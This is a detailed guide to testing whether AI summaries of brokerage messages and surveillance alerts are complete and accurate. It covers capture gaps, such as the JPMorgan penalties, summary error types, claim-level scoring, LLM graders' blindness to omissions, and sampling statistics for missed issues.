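| CFTC | J.P. Morgan Securities LLC | 2014 to 2023 | $200 million, with up to $100 million offset by the other two penalties |
| OCC | JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A. | Since at least 2019 | $250 million |
| Federal Reserve Board | JPMorgan Chase & Co. | 2014 to 2023 | About $98.2 million |

With the full offset, the three penalties total about $448 million. J.P. Morgan Securities admitted the facts about the size and causes of the gaps, while the bank neither admitted nor denied the OCC's findings.

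The gaps also undermined what the firm had told its regulator. In September 2020 it settled CFTC charges that included spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. In the settlement, it said its systems monitored trades on more than 40 futures and options exchanges. It has since said it didn't know about the gaps then. An AI digest of that month's alerts could have shown very few on the affected exchange, and a manager couldn't have told from it whether the trading was clean or the data was missing.

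A second OCC *Consent Order* required the bank to keep a complete inventory of its trading venues, reconcile order and trade data automatically where it could, and check how a change to one system would affect the systems before and after it. The bank also had to search the unsurveilled activity for misconduct and get the OCC's clearance before adding a trading venue. The OCC ended that order on March 30, 2026. Its *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2026) gives only one reason, that the bank's safety and soundness no longer required the consent order.

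These orders concern trading data and rest on commodities and banking law, so they don't interpret Rule 3110, but the same checks work for messages. If a system numbers its messages, software can flag missing and repeated numbers. Duplicates matter because they can hide missing messages in a total count, and because a model may describe a promise made once as repeated.

### What conversion leaves behind

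An archive often converts chats into a common format, and the surveillance software may then convert them again into plain text for the model. Each conversion can drop something. If an attached spreadsheet is dropped, the summary may say that the representative "sent a document" but omit the projected returns in it. If the software copies only the final version of a message and a representative changes "I guarantee" to "I expect" an hour after sending it, the first version is lost. Deleted messages can be lost the same way.

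Reactions are easy to overlook. Suppose the customer asks, "So I can't lose money on this?" and the representative answers with a thumbs-up. If the conversion drops the thumbs-up, the model receives a question with no reply, and the summary may imply that the representative ignored it.

Test messages can catch most of these losses if they contain an attachment, an image, an edit, a deletion and a reaction. The software should also count attachments before and after conversion, and leave a visible note in the text wherever it can't read an attachment. FINRA has found that some firms had no controls to confirm that paper records converted to electronic form were accurate, complete and readable, and chat conversions need the same confirmation.

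Sometimes every record arrives but a necessary field is missing. Alterna Securities, which FINRA fined $32,500 in another case reported with TD's, relied on supervisors to spot prearranged trades in a daily list that didn't show trade times. Thirty-five times, a principal at the firm sold bonds to another broker-dealer and bought them back for other customers, usually within five minutes. FINRA also found that nobody was assigned to supervise that principal's trades. Without trade times, neither a diligent supervisor nor a model summarising the list could have seen the five-minute gaps.

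Call transcripts can get words wrong or attribute the representative's promise to the customer. Translations can also lose ambiguity. The Spanish "te aseguro" can mean "I assure you" or something closer to "I guarantee you", and a reviewer who sees only the milder translation may not realize that the representative might have made a guarantee. FINRA has also found firms that didn't review messages in the non-English languages in which they do business.

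For calls, the firm can match the phone system's log against the recordings and the transcripts. It should compare durations as well as counts, since the counts will match even if a forty-minute call has only six minutes of transcript. Someone also has to listen to a sample of recordings while reading the transcripts, and a person fluent in the language has to check a sample of the translations.

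When a representative emails a proposal, answers questions in chat and finishes by phone, the archive may store the conversation as three unrelated items. A summary of the chat will then lack both the offer and the customer's decision. To join the items, the firm needs a directory that links each person's email addresses, usernames and phone numbers, so that the software can assemble a file by people and dates. If a chat ends with "call me" but the file contains no call, someone should look for one.

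### Text cut or passed over before the model reads it

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The limits on recent models are large, but months of chat with attachments can exceed them, and a firm may set a lower limit to save money. Some software then cuts the text to fit. If it cuts from the end, a three-week thread loses its last few days, which may be when the customer complained. A firm can catch this by having the software compare the length of the assembled file with the length of the text sent to the model, and stop or raise a warning when they differ.

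For large files, many products search for passages that seem relevant to a question and send the model only those. If the question is whether the representative promised a return, the search might select "I guarantee you'll have your money back" and miss "same arrangement as last time", which refers to a private loan to the representative's friend. The summary could accurately reflect the 20 passages selected from a file of 900 and still omit the loan.

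A firm can test retrieval by planting passages it knows to be relevant and checking whether the software selects them. The firm should log every selection so that a reviewer can see what text the model was given. For a single alert, it's usually simpler to skip retrieval and send the whole thread if it fits within the model's input limit.

### One day's reconciliation

Reconciliation means comparing what should have entered each step with what came out of it. Suppose a firm uses a model to write a daily digest of all its messages. On one day the source systems hold 50,000 messages, the archive holds 49,400, and the model receives 49,100. The archive is missing 600 messages, and another 300 were lost between the archive and the model, so the model received 98.2% of the day's messages.

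If the missing 900 messages came at random from across the firm, this would be a fairly small problem. A desk that sent 900 messages would lose about 16. If a scheme were discussed over ten messages, the model would almost certainly receive some of them, though a guarantee made in a single message would have a 1.8% chance of being lost.

Messages often aren't lost at random, because a failed feed or a missed enrolment removes a whole group of them at once. Suppose the municipal bond desk has just moved to a new chat system that nobody connected to the archive. The desk's 300 emails are archived, but after the move nobody added the desk to the list of groups whose messages go to the model, so the model receives neither its chats nor its emails.

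| Group | Source systems | Archive | Given to the model | Share received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail branches | 38,000 | 38,000 | 38,000 | 100% |
| Other desks | 11,100 | 11,100 | 11,100 | 100% |
| Municipal bond desk | 900 | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| Whole firm | 50,000 | 49,400 | 49,100 | 98.2% |

The firm has no surveillance of that desk, and the digest contains nothing about municipal bonds, so a manager could think there were no problems there. Similarly, at JPMorgan, the unsurveilled messages on the US exchange came largely from three algorithmic trading firms that used JPMorgan's access to the market. A firm should therefore calculate the match separately for each desk, channel and person, and investigate any group whose match falls to zero, however small the group is.

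Totals can also agree by accident. The archive would still hold 49,400 messages if it had lost 800 and stored 200 others twice. Matching each message's identifier reveals both problems, and comparing a digital fingerprint of the contents shows whether the text changed on the way.

Some differences are legitimate. The archive may exclude spam, a message sent just before midnight may arrive the next day, and one system may count an email to five people once while another counts it five times. The firm should record these reasons and explain any remaining difference. It should also check the starting figure of 50,000, which includes only the channels and people the firm knows about.

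Many firms give the model only the conversations their detection software has flagged. They can run the same comparison on a single file by matching the messages in the thread against those in the model's input.

### Marking an incomplete file

Reviewers need to see the results of these checks on the summary. A source list might read: "Made from 212 of 214 messages, March 3 to March 24. One spreadsheet not read. Call of March 19, 41 minutes, not transcribed." The surveillance software, not the model, should produce this list from its logs, because the model has no record of what failed to reach it and could invent a plausible total.

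If the list shows that anything is missing, the software should mark the file incomplete and prevent anyone from closing it based on the summary. The analyst then opens the spreadsheet and listens to the call, or records that an item is unrecoverable and passes the decision to the supervisory owner. FINRA's rules don't prescribe this procedure, but a firm would find it hard to defend a system that flagged a call as missing and still let an analyst close the alert.

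The firm can specify in its procedures which kinds of missing content don't count. Otherwise nearly every file could trigger a warning, because business emails are full of logos and signature images that the software can't read, and analysts will soon dismiss the warnings as they dismiss false alerts. The firm can reasonably exempt company logos, but not an image the representative chose to send, since it could be a screenshot of a private conversation.

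### Capture before review

Notice 26-14, FINRA's proposal on retail communications, deals mostly with reviewing messages that a firm already holds. A commenter argued that capture, not AI review, is the foundation of supervision, because AI can't review or score a message the firm never captured. The commenter also argued that FINRA underestimates the cost of compliance by concentrating on principals' review time, when capture is the highest expense and greatest regulatory risk for compliance technology departments.

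The point about order is clearly right, and the JPMorgan and TD cases support it, since both began with data that never reached a reviewer. The claim about cost included no figures. It also does not follow that review matters less, because a firm that captures every message but summarises them badly will still miss the guarantee.

The same comment complains that firms depend on outside vendors for capture. When a new platform appears, a firm has to wait for a vendor to build a connection to it and then test the result. If the platform later changes its software and the connection breaks, the firm, not the vendor, is liable. The comment proposes that FINRA either set minimum technical standards for capture or protect firms that can show they chose, tested and monitored their vendors carefully.

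The complaint is stronger when an existing connection breaks without warning than when a platform is new, since a firm can forbid a new platform until it has a working connection. Some protection seems fair for firms that test often and repair unexpected breaks quickly. That protection wouldn't have helped JPMorgan or TD much. JPMorgan used an outside company's surveillance system, but JPMorgan itself failed to configure the feeds and exempted them from testing. At TD, the firm's own departments failed to add the accounts.

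## Test whether the summaries are accurate

A model can receive every message in a thread and still summarize it incorrectly. To measure how often this happens, a firm needs a list of errors to look for and a way to count them. Published research helps with both, but most of it comes from medicine, science and customer service, so it can't supply the firm's own error rate.

### Seven errors that can change a disposition

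A misspelt product name rarely affects what happens to an alert. The errors below can, as the invented examples show.

| Error | Source record | AI summary | Effect on the disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The representative never mentions risk | "The representative explained the risks" | The analyst credits a warning nobody gave |
| Omission | "I guarantee you'll have your money back by June" | "They discussed the repayment date" | The analyst closes an alert that needed escalating |
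| Wrong speaker | The representative writes, "Let's keep this off email" | "The customer asked to keep this off email" | Nobody asks what the representative was hiding |
| Wrong date or sequence | A trader hears of a customer's large order at 10:00 and buys at 10:02 | "The trader bought, then heard of the order" | Possible front-running looks like coincidence |
| Lost negation or hedge | "I never approved that trade" | "The customer approved the trade" | An unauthorised trade looks authorised |
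| Softened tone | "You lied to me and I want my money back" | "The customer raised a concern about performance" | Nobody logs a complaint |
| Innocent reading presented as fact | "Same arrangement as last time?" "Yes" | "They confirmed the usual settlement terms" | Nobody asks what the arrangement was |

These examples all make a conversation look better than it was, but a summary can also make one look worse. If a representative writes "I'd expect it back by June, though nothing is certain" and the summary drops the second half, an analyst may escalate a harmless message. That mistake wastes some time, and the second reviewer will probably catch it. With the opposite mistake, the analyst closes the alert, so the error may never be caught.

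An innocent reading is the hardest of these errors to score, since "same arrangement as last time" could mean settlement terms or a private loan, and the thread may not show which. *FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar difficulty with contact-centre calls, where AI-generated claims about a caller's mood or the root cause of a problem often have no correct answer to check against. For surveillance, the simplest rule is to count any interpretation the source doesn't state as unsupported. The summary can quote the phrase and leave its meaning to the analyst.

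Commercial products make these kinds of errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three AI scribes, products that write clinical notes from consultations. One note recorded that a patient had denied swelling and redness, when the patient had reported inflamed knees and the examination had found both. Another listed a cancer under the patient's mother instead of the grandmother. A third recorded a heart test as done when it had yet to be booked. A fourth put a symptom in the routine booking advice when the clinician had called it a reason for urgent contact. In surveillance, similar errors could reverse a denial, blame the wrong person, record a proposed trade as executed, or turn a threat of legal action into a query.

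Researchers classify errors differently. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a framework for evaluating summaries of dialogue, counts wrong speakers, wrong order and changed meaning as kinds of hallucination, while Fox and colleagues put additions and wrong output in separate classes. A vendor that quotes a single hallucination rate should therefore explain which errors it counted and whether they include omissions.

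### Scoring a summary claim by claim

Claim-level scoring starts with the source. A reviewer lists the facts in it that matter to the disposition, and does so before seeing the summary, because a fluent summary can make its own selection of facts look like the obvious one. The reviewer then splits the summary into claims, each making one statement that could be true or false, and looks for each claim in the source. This gives two figures:

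support = supported claims / all claims

coverage = facts included / facts that matter

Fabrications lower support, and omissions lower coverage. An error such as a wrong date lowers both, because the summary makes an unsupported claim and omits the correct date.

Suppose a customer complains in a chat about losing money in a bond fund, and the representative promises to cover the loss. A reviewer finds ten relevant facts in the thread. The model generates this summary: "The customer bought a bond fund in March for $40,000 on the representative's recommendation. It has since lost $3,000. She said he had described it as safe and that she wanted to complain. He attributed the loss to rising interest rates, and they arranged a call for Tuesday."

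| Fact in the source | In the summary? |
|---|---|
| The customer bought the fund in March | Yes |
| She invested $40,000 | Yes |
| The representative recommended it | Yes |
| It has lost $3,000 | Yes |
| She says he described it as safe | Yes |
| She wants to complain | Yes |
| He blames rising interest rates | Yes |
| She needs the money this autumn | No |
| He promises to cover the loss himself | No |
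| They arrange a call for Thursday | No, the summary has Tuesday |

The source supports seven of the summary's eight claims, so support is 87.5%. The summary includes seven of the ten facts, so coverage is 70%. A vendor could present either figure as respectable, but the summary is useless for supervising the representative because it omits the promise of a private payment, which a supervisor most needed to know about. An analyst who relied on it would log an ordinary complaint about a falling fund, and nobody would look for a payment from the representative to the customer.

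The formula gives the promise and the day of the call equal weight, so an obvious fix is to weight the facts by consequence. If the promise counts for 10, the complaint and the word "safe" for 5 each, and the other seven facts for 1 each, the total is 27 and the summary scores 15, or 56%. Weighting improves the measure, but averaging across summaries can still hide a serious omission. If 99 summaries include everything and one omits only the promise, that summary scores 63% but the average is 99.6%.

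A summary should therefore fail if it omits any critical fact, whatever else it includes. The firm lists the critical facts, such as promises, complaints, customer instructions, private payments and requests to change channel. It then reports the share of summaries that fail alongside average support and coverage.

The list has to be in writing because people and models judge importance differently. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two advanced models graded the importance of the same clinical details. Their agreement was 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written rubric, two graders reached 0.66, although the models and the details were also different.

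A firm should score AI summaries against the source records rather than against notes its analysts wrote on old alerts, because those notes may contain errors too. In the same study, Fox and colleagues used AI models to check 98 clinician-written reference notes against their transcripts, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. The averages were 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The models may have been too strict, but the results still support checking against the source record.

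Because a model's output varies, the reviewer should also score several summaries of each thread.

### What published tests have found

The audit of AI scribes is among the most detailed recent tests of commercial products. Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted, through the three products as they stood in June and August 2026, which produced 565 notes. They used AI models to flag possible errors, then used two models from different developers to try to refute each one. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes. The scribes had no access to patient records, which might have prevented some invented names, sexes and dates. Excluding those errors, the rate was 24.8%.

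Fox and colleagues' finding about how errors are counted is more useful to a firm than their error rate, because a rate means little unless the firm knows what instruction produced it. On a sample of the candidate errors, they replaced the strict instruction to the AI reviewer with a lenient one and changed nothing else. The share of candidates the reviewer confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard applied. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for summarisation studies, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6% in the medical literature, and differences of this kind may explain much of that spread.

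It also matters whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. The lowest figure in that range matches the result of *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), in which 50 doctors checked 450 AI-written notes sentence by sentence. The doctors found fabrications in 1.47% of the notes' sentences and judged that the notes had wrongly omitted 3.45% of the transcripts' sentences. Those rates look small, but the average note had about 29 sentences and the average transcript about 110. Counting only errors that could have changed a diagnosis or treatment, there was about one fabrication for every five notes and nearly two omissions for every three notes. These figures pool 18 experimental set-ups, some of them poor, so a well-tuned system should do better.

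Tuning also has to be tested, because a change that sounds like an improvement can make the summaries less accurate. In the same study, one rewrite of the prompt cut major omissions from 24 to 10 across 25 notes. But when the model first extracted facts from the transcript and then wrote the note, major fabrications rose to 25, from 4 with the prompt used before that rewrite.

Newer general-purpose models still don't summarize as well as careful human writers. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Reviewers who didn't know which was which ranked the human summary higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons. The human summaries were more informative and more faithful to the source, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on coherence.

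This comparison is limited evidence about surveillance for two reasons. First, the human writers presumably took more care than a Level 1 analyst with a full queue can. Second, Liu and colleagues checked claims against outside knowledge as well as the source, but in surveillance a true statement that isn't in the source record is still a fabrication. When they checked against the source alone, the human summaries scored below the models' average on one of the five datasets.

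*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by 10 models for lost hedges that made conclusions broader than the original, such as a result about a study's participants restated as a fact about people in general. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B did this in 26% to 73% of cases, while summaries by the Claude models didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made overgeneralisation more likely, and this finding may stay relevant for longer. A firm shouldn't count "be accurate" in a prompt as a control.

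A trial from early 2024 is still cited because a securities regulator ran it. Amazon Web Services tested Meta's Llama2-70B for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission. ACS's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* reports that the model did worse than people on every criterion, and interest.co.nz gives the blind scores as 81% for people and 47% for the model. The model summarised five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, according to a news report quoted in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. The trial is only of historical interest because it used so few documents and such an old model.

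### From clinics and call centres to trading desks

Nobody appears to have published an accuracy test of AI summaries of surveillance alerts or traders' chats. *ReguSim* (2026) has language models judge whether a marked trade is market manipulation, but this tests detection rather than summarization.

The closest evidence comes from the British bank NatWest. *AUTOSUMM* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the bank's own system, which used GPT-3.5 Turbo to summarise about 12,000 customer conversations a month for more than 300 advisers. The paper reports 94% factual consistency. In a two-week sample of over 300 summaries, advisers left 89% unedited and made major corrections to 1%.

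These figures are encouraging for customer service, but they provide little evidence about supervision. A summary may be unedited because nobody checked it. An adviser who was on the call can spot errors that an analyst can't, but an adviser who made an improper promise has no reason to add it to the notes. The edit rate therefore can't measure the omission that matters most for surveillance. The bank also used the share of named entities (people, dates, sums and so on) in a summary as a rough measure of coverage, but this wouldn't detect a missing promise such as "I'll cover it", which contains no named entities.

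NatWest's experience with short calls is more useful. Gupta and colleagues found that summaries of short conversations were worse and contained more hallucinations, so the bank stopped summarising transcripts of fewer than 50 words and calls under three minutes. The representative's guarantee, at nine words, is well below that word limit. A surveillance team can't ignore short messages, but it can leave them unsummarised and have analysts read the originals.

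Summaries of traders' conversations probably contain the same kinds of error as summaries in medicine and customer service, but probably at different rates, because patients and bank customers are usually trying to make themselves understood, while someone hiding misconduct is trying to hide their meaning. If two traders have agreed that "lunch" means a payment, a summary saying they arranged lunch could score 100% for both support and coverage even though it misses the payment. Claim-level scoring can't detect that error unless the person listing the facts knows the desk, its slang and what the traders did next.

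Ordinary slang can also be ambiguous. "Done" can confirm a trade or mean that someone has finished for the day. In the scribe audit, Fox and colleagues found that one product replaced an inaudible patient name with "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. When a message is unclear, a surveillance model could likewise present a guess as fact, for example by attaching a nickname to the wrong customer.

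There is little evidence on AI summaries of text in languages other than English. A review of 30 medical studies, cited in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, found that 87% used only English text. A firm whose traders switch between English and Cantonese mid-sentence needs to test summaries of that kind of text, with reviewers who are fluent in both languages.

Misconduct is also so rare that a random sample of threads may contain none. The firm can add past escalated cases and planted passages to the test, but it should report their results separately from those of the random sample. It can calculate statistically how many such cases it needs.

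### AI models as graders

Scoring 300 threads by hand would take 100 hours at a hypothetical 20 minutes per thread, so firms and vendors often have a second model grade the summaries. These graders, which researchers call LLM judges, are much better at finding errors in a summary than omissions.

Fox and colleagues tested this with pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. They measured how reliably eight grader designs scored the flawed note lower, where 0.5 is chance. The graders reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered text, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the prompt and combining several votes didn't produce a usable detector.

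An earlier experiment, *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), suggests why. It gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. The best model averaged 71.2% on a score that penalises both missed and wrong answers, although three other models scored at least 86.2% at finding inserted lines. Fu and colleagues propose that a model's attention mechanism has nothing to attend to where text is absent. When they marked each gap with a placeholder, scores rose by 35.7% on average. The models tested are now old, but the 2026 clinical results show the same weakness.

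A grader does better with specific facts to look for, so the firm can have the model list the facts in the source and check each one against the summary, rather than ask it whether anything is missing. Fox and colleagues detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones when they used this method in a single prompt. When they split it into separate steps, they detected 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. Both versions did poorly when the missing fact was mentioned again elsewhere in the note.

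Even at the better detection rate, the grader would miss most omissions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 surveillance summaries omit a critical fact, and the grader performs as the single prompt did on clinical notes. It would flag about 18 of the 50 and miss the other 32. It would also wrongly flag about 59 of the 950 complete summaries.

*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) reports a result that looks more favourable. It compared a GPT-4o grader and human annotators with an expert's labels on 522 customer-support cases, and the grader matched the expert's labels better than the annotators did on almost every measure. But the grader answered three set questions: whether the summary covered the customer's issue, captured the agent's commitment, and was true to the conversation. That fits the clinical findings quite well, since the questions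 specified what to check. In the bond fund chat, "Did the representative promise to pay anything, and is that in the summary?" is a far better question than "Is the summary complete?"

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) instead changes the source and leaves the summary alone. Applied to the bond fund chat, the method would replace "I'll cover the loss" with something like "I'll explain the loss" and measure how much the summary's probability falls under a language model. The drop should be larger if the summary mentions the promise than if it omits it. On 80 matched pairs of meeting summaries, the method scored 0.764 to 0.825 at telling omissions from inclusions, where 0.5 is again chance, and the best text-only method tested scored 0.640. However, the method also reacts to harmless rewording, and after an adjustment for that it scored only 0.591 to 0.624. Someone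 also has to choose the fact to test, so the method can't discover a promise that nobody has noticed.

High agreement with experts can make a grader look more accurate than it is. In the scribe audit, two clinicians upheld 32 of the 33 AI-confirmed errors they reviewed, but they also upheld all 13 of the AI-rejected candidates mixed in with them. Either the AI reviewers were rejecting real errors or, as Fox and colleagues acknowledge, clinicians asked to check a flag tend to accept it. A firm should therefore have experts examine summaries the grader passed as well as those it flagged, without telling them which are which.

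Models may also grade their own writing too generously. Liu and colleagues therefore discarded each model's grades of its own summaries, and a firm can similarly choose a grader from a different developer. To test the grader, the firm can then delete known promises from good summaries and count how many deletions it finds.

### Links back to the source

Reviewers can easily find many errors if each claim links to the message behind it. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a system that does this for heart-failure patients' records. In a small pilot, physicians who relied on its summaries often reviewed charts faster without losing accuracy. The system also used a preset list of items that each summary had to include.

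A surveillance version might require the summary to address promises, complaints, instructions, payments and changes of channel, giving either a link or the words "none found" for each. The firm also has to test whether each "none found" is correct.

A link can make a false claim look well founded. The claim "The customer accepted the explanation" might link to a real message from the right customer that reads, "ok, call me Thursday." Software can confirm that the message exists and that any quoted words match it, but a person or a tested grader has to decide whether the message supports the claim. The firm can measure the share of links whose message supports the claim. In the bond fund summary, seven of eight links would pass, and the eighth would fail because the summary gives the day as Tuesday and the linked message gives it as Thursday. The links help analysts catch such errors only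 if analysts open them.

Links don't help an analyst find omissions, because a missing claim has no link. An analyst could follow all eight links in that summary and never see the promise. The software can partly fix this by highlighting every unlinked message in the thread, which would make the promise stand out in a short chat. In a thread of several hundred messages, most would be highlighted and the analyst would soon stop looking. For those threads, the software can at least copy the flagged message word for word from the archive and put it above the summary, so the analyst can see it even if the summary omits it.

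## Measure how many issues are missed

Scoring summaries claim by claim shows how often they leave out something important, but not how many real problems the firm misses as a result. An analyst may catch an omission by opening the original, or may read a good summary and still close an alert that needed escalating. To count missed problems, a firm has to look for them among the items it dismissed.

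Overall accuracy, the share of decisions that were right, is a poor measure of how many issues are missed, because misconduct is so rare that a process can get nearly every decision right without finding any. RegTech Analyst's *Reducing false positives in AI risk detection* gives the example of a model that labels every message compliant, which could be 99.99% accurate and never detect a fraudulent email.

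The same thing happens with less extreme numbers. In *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (2010), Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot had two teams re-review 5,000 documents from a merger investigation. The original lawyers had marked 488 as responsive, meaning relevant to what the Justice Department had requested. One team agreed with the lawyers on 76% of the documents but found only 49% of the 488. Someone who marked every document non-responsive would have agreed with the lawyers on 90% of the documents and found none of the 488.

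### Recall and elusion

Call something a true issue if, by the firm's written criteria, an analyst should have escalated it. Then:

recall = true issues found / all true issues in the population

missed-issue rate = 1 − recall

elusion rate = true issues among closed items / all closed items

Recall and the missed-issue rate are hard to interpret unless the firm states which population they cover. A firm might find 95% of the issues in its alerts but only 60% of those in all its messages, because its detection software never flagged most of the rest. The elusion rate covers only closed items.

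Elusion rates nearly always look small, because they divide a few missed issues by a huge number of harmless items. In an article on validating legal document review, Ahmadia and colleagues, in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026), point out that an elusion rate of 3% can go with a recall of 55%, 75% or 95%. It depends on how common the relevant documents are and how large the two piles are. To convert one into the other, a firm also needs the number of issues it found:

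recall = found / (found + elusion rate × closed items)

Suppose analysts close 20,000 alerts with an elusion rate of 0.2%, so they miss 40 issues. With that same elusion rate, recall is 71% if they found 100 other issues, but 20% if they found only 10.

### Re-reading closed alerts

The most direct way to measure missed issues is to draw closed alerts at random and have an experienced reviewer read each one without seeing the summary or the earlier disposition. Mixing in some escalated alerts helps keep her from expecting every file to be harmless. She should read the original conversation in the archive, since the text the model received may be missing an attachment.

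Suppose analysts close 20,000 alerts in a quarter based on summaries and escalate 100 others that prove to be true issues. A reviewer re-reads a random 1,500 of the closed alerts and finds no missed issues. There could easily still be some among the other 18,500.

If the elusion rate is p, the chance that 1,500 random closed alerts contain no issue is about (1 − p) multiplied by itself 1,500 times. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

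(1 − p)^1,500 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 1,500 = 0.2%

Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three: after a clean sample of n items, the upper limit is about 3/n. In this example:

missed issues ≤ 0.2% × 20,000 = 40

recall ≥ 100 / (100 + 40) = 71%

So the firm can't rule out that it missed nearly three issues in ten.

Now suppose she finds three misses. The best estimate of the elusion rate is 3/1,500, or 0.2%, which again means 40 missed issues and a recall of 71%. But piles with quite different miss rates could produce a sample with three misses. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.04% to 0.58%, or 8 to 117 missed issues. At the lower rate, a sample of this size would contain three or more misses only 2.5% of the time, and at the higher rate it would contain three or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

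| Result of re-reading | Elusion rate | Missed issues | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No misses in 1,500 | Up to 0.2% | Up to 40 | At least 71% |
| Three misses in 1,500 | 0.04% to 0.58% | 8 to 117 | 46% to 93% |
| No misses in 9,000 | Up to 0.02% | Up to 4 | At least 96% |

The middle row uses what Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, calls an exact interval, which contains the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level. The usual textbook approximation would put its lower end slightly below zero, which is impossible.

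The last row shows what it takes to rule out five or more missed issues. A sample of that size is a large part of the whole pile, so the rule of three overstates the work and a different formula applies. If five missed issues were in the pile, each would escape a sample of n alerts with a chance of about 1 − n/20,000, so the firm needs:

(1 − n / 20,000)^5 = 0.05, so n ≈ 9,000

At a hypothetical three minutes per alert, re-reading 1,500 alerts takes 75 hours and re-reading 9,000 takes 450 hours. Reading all 20,000 originals would have taken 1,000 hours, so a firm that wants strong proof from a single quarter gives up nearly half of the time its summaries could have saved.

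Pooling samples from several quarters takes less work. Suppose a firm closes 80,000 alerts in a year, checks a sample of 1,500 each quarter, and finds no missed issues in any of the four samples. The upper limit is then 0.05% of closed alerts, or 40 missed issues in the year. If the firm found 400 issues that year, recall is at least 91%. The firm can only pool quarters in which the model, the instructions and the analysts' procedures stayed much the same.

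Vendors often describe a sample by its margin of error, which can make a weak result look precise. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) explains that "±5% at a 95% confidence level" is just an indirect way of saying a random sample of 385, and "±2%" a sample of 2,400. Neither margin applies to recall. The sample of 1,500 has a margin of about ±2.5% by the same convention, but with three misses, recall could be anywhere from 46% to 93%.

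These calculations assume that the re-reader is never wrong. If she recognises only 80% of the issues she reads, the clean sample of 1,500 is consistent with up to 50 missed issues, and recall could be as low as 67%. If she recognises half, there could be up to 80 missed issues and recall could be as low as 56%. The firm can estimate her own recall by including alerts with known issues among those she re-reads, provided she hasn't handled them before. She may also mark harmless alerts as misses, but there will be few of these and a second reader can check them all.

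### Planting known cases

Random samples contain so few issues that a firm may prefer to plant test cases. It creates messages or trades with a known problem, runs them through the system without telling the analysts, and counts how many the analysts escalate. Each test case needs a hidden label so that someone can remove it before it enters a customer's file or a report to a regulator.

Testing with planted cases takes a much smaller sample, because every planted case is an issue. If analysts find all 30 planted cases, they could still be missing up to 10% of such cases, by the rule of three. To show recall above 95% with 95% confidence, a firm needs 59 planted cases and no misses. If analysts find 90 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 82% to 95%.

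Recall on planted cases will usually be higher than recall on real misconduct. A compliance officer who plants "I guarantee you'll have your money back by June" is testing whether the process catches an obvious guarantee. Real representatives write things like "you know I'd never let you down on this one." Cases reused from past escalations have a related problem, because someone already caught each of them. A firm can narrow the gap in recall by having former traders write the cases, splitting promises across several messages, and hiding them in long threads.

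Planted cases are better at revealing that something is broken. *Market Watch 79* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes a firm that bought a surveillance system whose insider-dealing test needed both a sharp price move and a news story to produce an alert. The news feed was switched off, so the test could not produce any alerts, and nobody noticed for more than three years. The firm found out when the FCA asked about some suspicious trading. Running one planted trade through the system on the first day, with a matching price move and news story, would have exposed the fault.

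### Judging the same alerts twice

In a parallel run, one group of reviewers reads the originals while another works from summaries. Both groups judge the same alerts without seeing each other's decisions, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements by checking the originals. This is the only one of the measurements that directly compares summaries with the practice they would replace.

Comparing the two groups' lists can also help estimate how many issues both missed. Suppose the readers of originals find 80 issues, the readers of summaries find 75, and 60 are on both lists. The first group found 60 of the second group's 75 issues, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the issues, the total is 100. The two lists together contain 95, so both groups missed about five.

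That estimate is probably too low, because the groups tend to miss the same issues. An issue that is hard to see in the original, such as two traders using "lunch" to mean a payment, is likely to be hard to see in a summary too. The firm should therefore have the senior reviewer read a sample of the alerts that both groups closed. People who know they are in a trial may also read more carefully than usual. At 100 issues a quarter, a month of double review produces only about 33 issues to compare, enough to detect a large difference between the groups but not a small one.

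### Messages that raised no alert

Everything so far concerns alerts, but 99.9% of the daily messages at the large institution described earlier raised none. Even a perfect review of the alerts would reveal nothing about those messages.

Useful alerts are weak evidence that a surveillance system isn't missing other issues. The FCA describes a firm that built its own test for insider dealing in corporate bonds. Because of a coding mistake, the test raised an alert only if the firm also traded the bond on the day its price moved. This made no difference for bonds that traded every day, but the test could miss a suspicious purchase of a bond that seldom traded. The fault lasted for years because the test produced a reasonable number of alerts, and they were good enough to lead to genuine reports of suspicious trades. The compliance team found the fault only when someone in the front office raised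 a concern and the team found no matching alert.

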